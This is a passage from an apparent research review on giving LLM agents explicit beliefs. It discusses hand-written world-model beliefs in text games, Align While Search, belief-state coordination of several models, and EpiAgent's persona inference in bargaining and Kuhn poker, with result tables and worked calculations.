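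Neither task tested an incorrect filter either. Suppose the program assumes that growls are right 85% of the time when the true figure is 65%. After two growls from the left, it reports a 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left, and the model opens the right-hand door with a calculated expected reward of 6.7. The true probability is 0.78, which gives an expected reward of −14.7. The transcript contains evidence of the error, because pairs of growls disagree 45.5% of the time instead of 25.5%, but the model is not given the transcript. The program raises a flag only when an observation is impossible under its rules, and no growl is impossible. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest including unknown probabilities in the belief, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, but did not build this.

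### Beliefs the agent can ask about

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a belief to consult in addition to its transcript. The agent can also query its world model, a program that predicts the effects of actions, about things such as where an object is likely to be, without using up a step. This is meant to encourage the agent to gather information, for example by opening a cupboard to see what is inside.

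They tested the idea in three text games: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school experiments) and BabyAI (a grid of cells, most of them out of view). They wrote the beliefs by hand from the games' own rules. An object starts out equally likely to be in any place where the game can put it, and the program rules out each place the agent has searched.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. Without access to the belief, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove until it ran out of steps. With access, it queried the belief, which gave seven possible locations for the egg, each with probability 0.14. It searched five of them and queried again, which left the sink and the garbage can at 0.5 each, and the egg turned out to be in the garbage can.

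The belief helped here mainly by ruling out shelves, cabinets and drawers, where the game never puts eggs. That fact came from the game's rules, and the agent could not have inferred it from the transcript. In a ScienceWorld task, a smaller model without the belief planted an orange seed in a bathtub and failed. With the belief, it asked where to find a flower pot and received the answer "greenhouse" with probability 1, which is useful knowledge but involves no uncertainty.

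The same episode shows why the transcript is worth keeping. The hand-written belief gave the seed an equal probability of being in each of six rooms, although the task description placed it in the bathroom. The agent went straight to the bathroom because the description was still in its transcript.

In one of two controls run by Kumar and colleagues, the agent remembered what it had seen but held no belief about unseen objects. It did worse than the agent with the full belief, so record-keeping alone does not explain the full belief's advantage. However, the control also lacked the placement rules. Kumar and colleagues did not run the fairer test of giving the plain agent those rules in its instructions.

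The second control tests the effect of the probabilities alone. It uses a version of ALFWorld in which some places are much more likely than others to hold the object, with the $r$-th most likely place having probability proportional to $1/r^{1.25}$. One agent received the possible places with their probabilities, and another received the same places in random order without probabilities. Both eventually solved about the same number of tasks, but the agent with probabilities solved them sooner. With seven places, searching from most to least likely finds the object after 2.4 places on average, compared with 4 in random order.

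All three models tested did better with an explicit belief and a program that rejects invalid actions than as plain agents. Sonnet 4.6 gained little in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which it nearly solved unaided, and more in BabyAI. An explicit belief seems to help when a task is hard for the model, so the gain on a given task may shrink as models improve.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Cheng Qian and colleagues gave agents a perfect simulator of their environment. The agents often failed to use it or misread its output, and some did worse when they had to use it.

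### When the language model supplies the belief

Hand-written rules are available only in small worlds, so *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gets them from a language model instead. The agent writes hypotheses about a household, for example that mugs are often near the sink, and turns them into probabilities over places to look. For each place, the language model generates what the agent might see there, and the agent works out how that would change its probabilities. It then goes to the place where it expects the entropy of those probabilities to fall most.

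The table gives success rates in ALFWorld. Reflexion has the agent comment on its own attempts, and ReflAct has it restate its situation in relation to the goal at every turn, but neither keeps probabilities.

| Agent | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Reflexion | 82.1% | 51.3% |
| ReflAct | 93.3% | 60.5% |
| Align While Search | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Keeping an explicit belief greatly helped the weaker model, but with GPT-4 it worked slightly worse than asking the model to describe its situation. Align While Search failed a third of the tasks that involved examining an object, and ReflAct solved all of them.

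Bae and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time.

| Search rule | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random unsearched place | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Likeliest place, belief never updated | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| Likeliest place, belief updated | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Tree search, belief updated | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Tree search and information gain | 87.4% | 13.8 |

Updating the belief saved nearly three steps but did not raise the success rate. The further gains came from the way the agent searched.

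The gain from the last row is hard to credit to better reasoning about information. Suppose one look settles whether the object is in a place and gives no clue about the others. Looking in a place with probability $p$ then lowers the entropy on average by

$$h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This function rises until $p=\tfrac12$ and is symmetric about that point. If $p$ is the highest probability, any other place has a probability of at most $p$ and at most $1-p$, so its $h$ cannot be larger. Searching the likeliest place therefore always gives the most information, and the two rules agree. So the measured difference must come from clues that one place gives about another, or from extra searching that makes up for wrong beliefs.

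The agent's beliefs were probably wrong fairly often. The agent can turn its hypotheses into probabilities by asking the model or by simple word matching, and word matching did better with every model. With the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 46.2% without the method, 52.9% when the model set the probabilities, and 67.9% with word matching. Other small models, which most need help with their beliefs, often failed to generate reliable imagined observations, and their rankings of places then barely changed as they searched.

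### Several models answering one question

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, use beliefs to coordinate several language models on reasoning problems. A coordinator model writes a short strategy, three others answer without seeing one another's answers, and the coordinator combines the results. A small network attached to each model turns the model's past actions and observations into a list of numbers, its "belief state". These numbers determine how randomly the model chooses words and how strongly the program discourages repetition.

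This belief is not a probability distribution, and no step applies Bayes' rule. The network learns by trial and error which settings lead to good combined answers. Xie and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium in which each model's settings are a best response to its beliefs about the others. But with only two controls, a model can do little to respond to what another is likely to write.

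On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the system with Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.5% and used about 1,630 tokens (word fragments) per question, while three rounds of debate between models scored 71.6% and used about 2,155. Removing the component that combines the belief states lowered the system's score to 75.3%. Removing the coordinator's short strategy hint lowered it more, to 71.4%, and replacing the hint with a long, detailed strategy lowered it to 72.3%.

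They also let each model see everything the others wrote. According to their summary, this raised performance by 1.1% and token use by 42.4%, so the models lost little performance by working separately on problems that each could attempt alone.

### Inferring what kind of opponent one faces

*EpiAgent* (2026) deals with beliefs about peers in the sense used in earlier sections. It uses two games: a buyer and a seller bargaining over a price, and five rounds of Kuhn poker, which is played with three cards (jack, queen and king). Each player secretly receives a persona, such as "patient" or "urgent" in bargaining and "over-bluffer" or "folder" in poker. Before each move, the agent writes a guess about the opponent's persona, then chooses its move based on that guess and the transcript.

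One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, both guesses the opponent's persona and chooses moves. It learns by playing against itself, and training alternates between the two jobs every ten rounds. The reward for a guess is the log probability of the opponent's next move given the guessed persona, so training never requires the true persona. The same model supplies that probability, which suits self-play because the opponent is a copy of it. The test opponents also all used the same base model, so an opponent built on a different model would be a harder test.

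After training, the researchers replaced the agent's guesses with either random ones or the true persona. The table gives average rewards against a ReAct opponent. The first column is for a model with the same kind of training but no guessing stage.

| Game and role | No guesses | Random guesses | Learned guesses | True persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, buyer | 0.104 | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
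| Bargaining, seller | 0.390 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, moving first | 0.190 | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Poker, moving second | 0.109 | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |

Learned guesses beat random ones in every comparison, so the content of the guesses matters. The evidence for having guesses at all is more mixed. As the first player in poker, the agent did no better than the model without guesses, but as the seller it beat that model even with random guesses. Averaged over five kinds of opponent, *EpiAgent* did best in both games and both roles.

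Another ablation kept the guessing stage but trained only the moves. As the seller, this version averaged 0.204 over the five opponents, compared with 0.248 for the model without guesses and 0.321 for the full method. When moving first in poker, it scored 0.031, compared with 0.040 for the model without guesses and 0.091 for the full method. The guessing stage helped only when the guesses were trained too.

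The reward for guesses does not teach Bayesian beliefs. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be an over-bluffer, who bets 90% of the time, or a folder, who bets 10% of the time. The next move is a bet with probability 0.5. Guessing either persona earns −1.20 on average, but guessing "balanced", a persona who bets half the time, earns −0.69, even if the evidence has already ruled that persona out. A correct belief would assign probability 0.5 to each of the two real candidates, which matters when the agent could make a move that would tell them apart.

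The agent also stops at first-order beliefs. It guesses the opponent's persona but not what the opponent believes about it. Bluffing shows what this leaves out. Each player puts one chip in the pot, and the agent, moving first with a jack, can check (pass without betting) and lose its chip, or bet one more. A king always calls the bet. If a queen folds with probability $f$, betting is worth

$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\big(f-2(1-f)\big)=1.5f-2$$

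and beats checking, which is worth −1, when $f$ is above 2/3. A belief about the opponent's persona can supply $f$, and for an opponent with fixed habits that is all the agent needs. But if a queen calls in the first round and the jack is revealed, a thinking opponent will fold less often in the next four. An agent that wants to bluff later may do better to play honestly first, and to plan that it needs a belief at the second nesting level, about what the opponent now expects of it.
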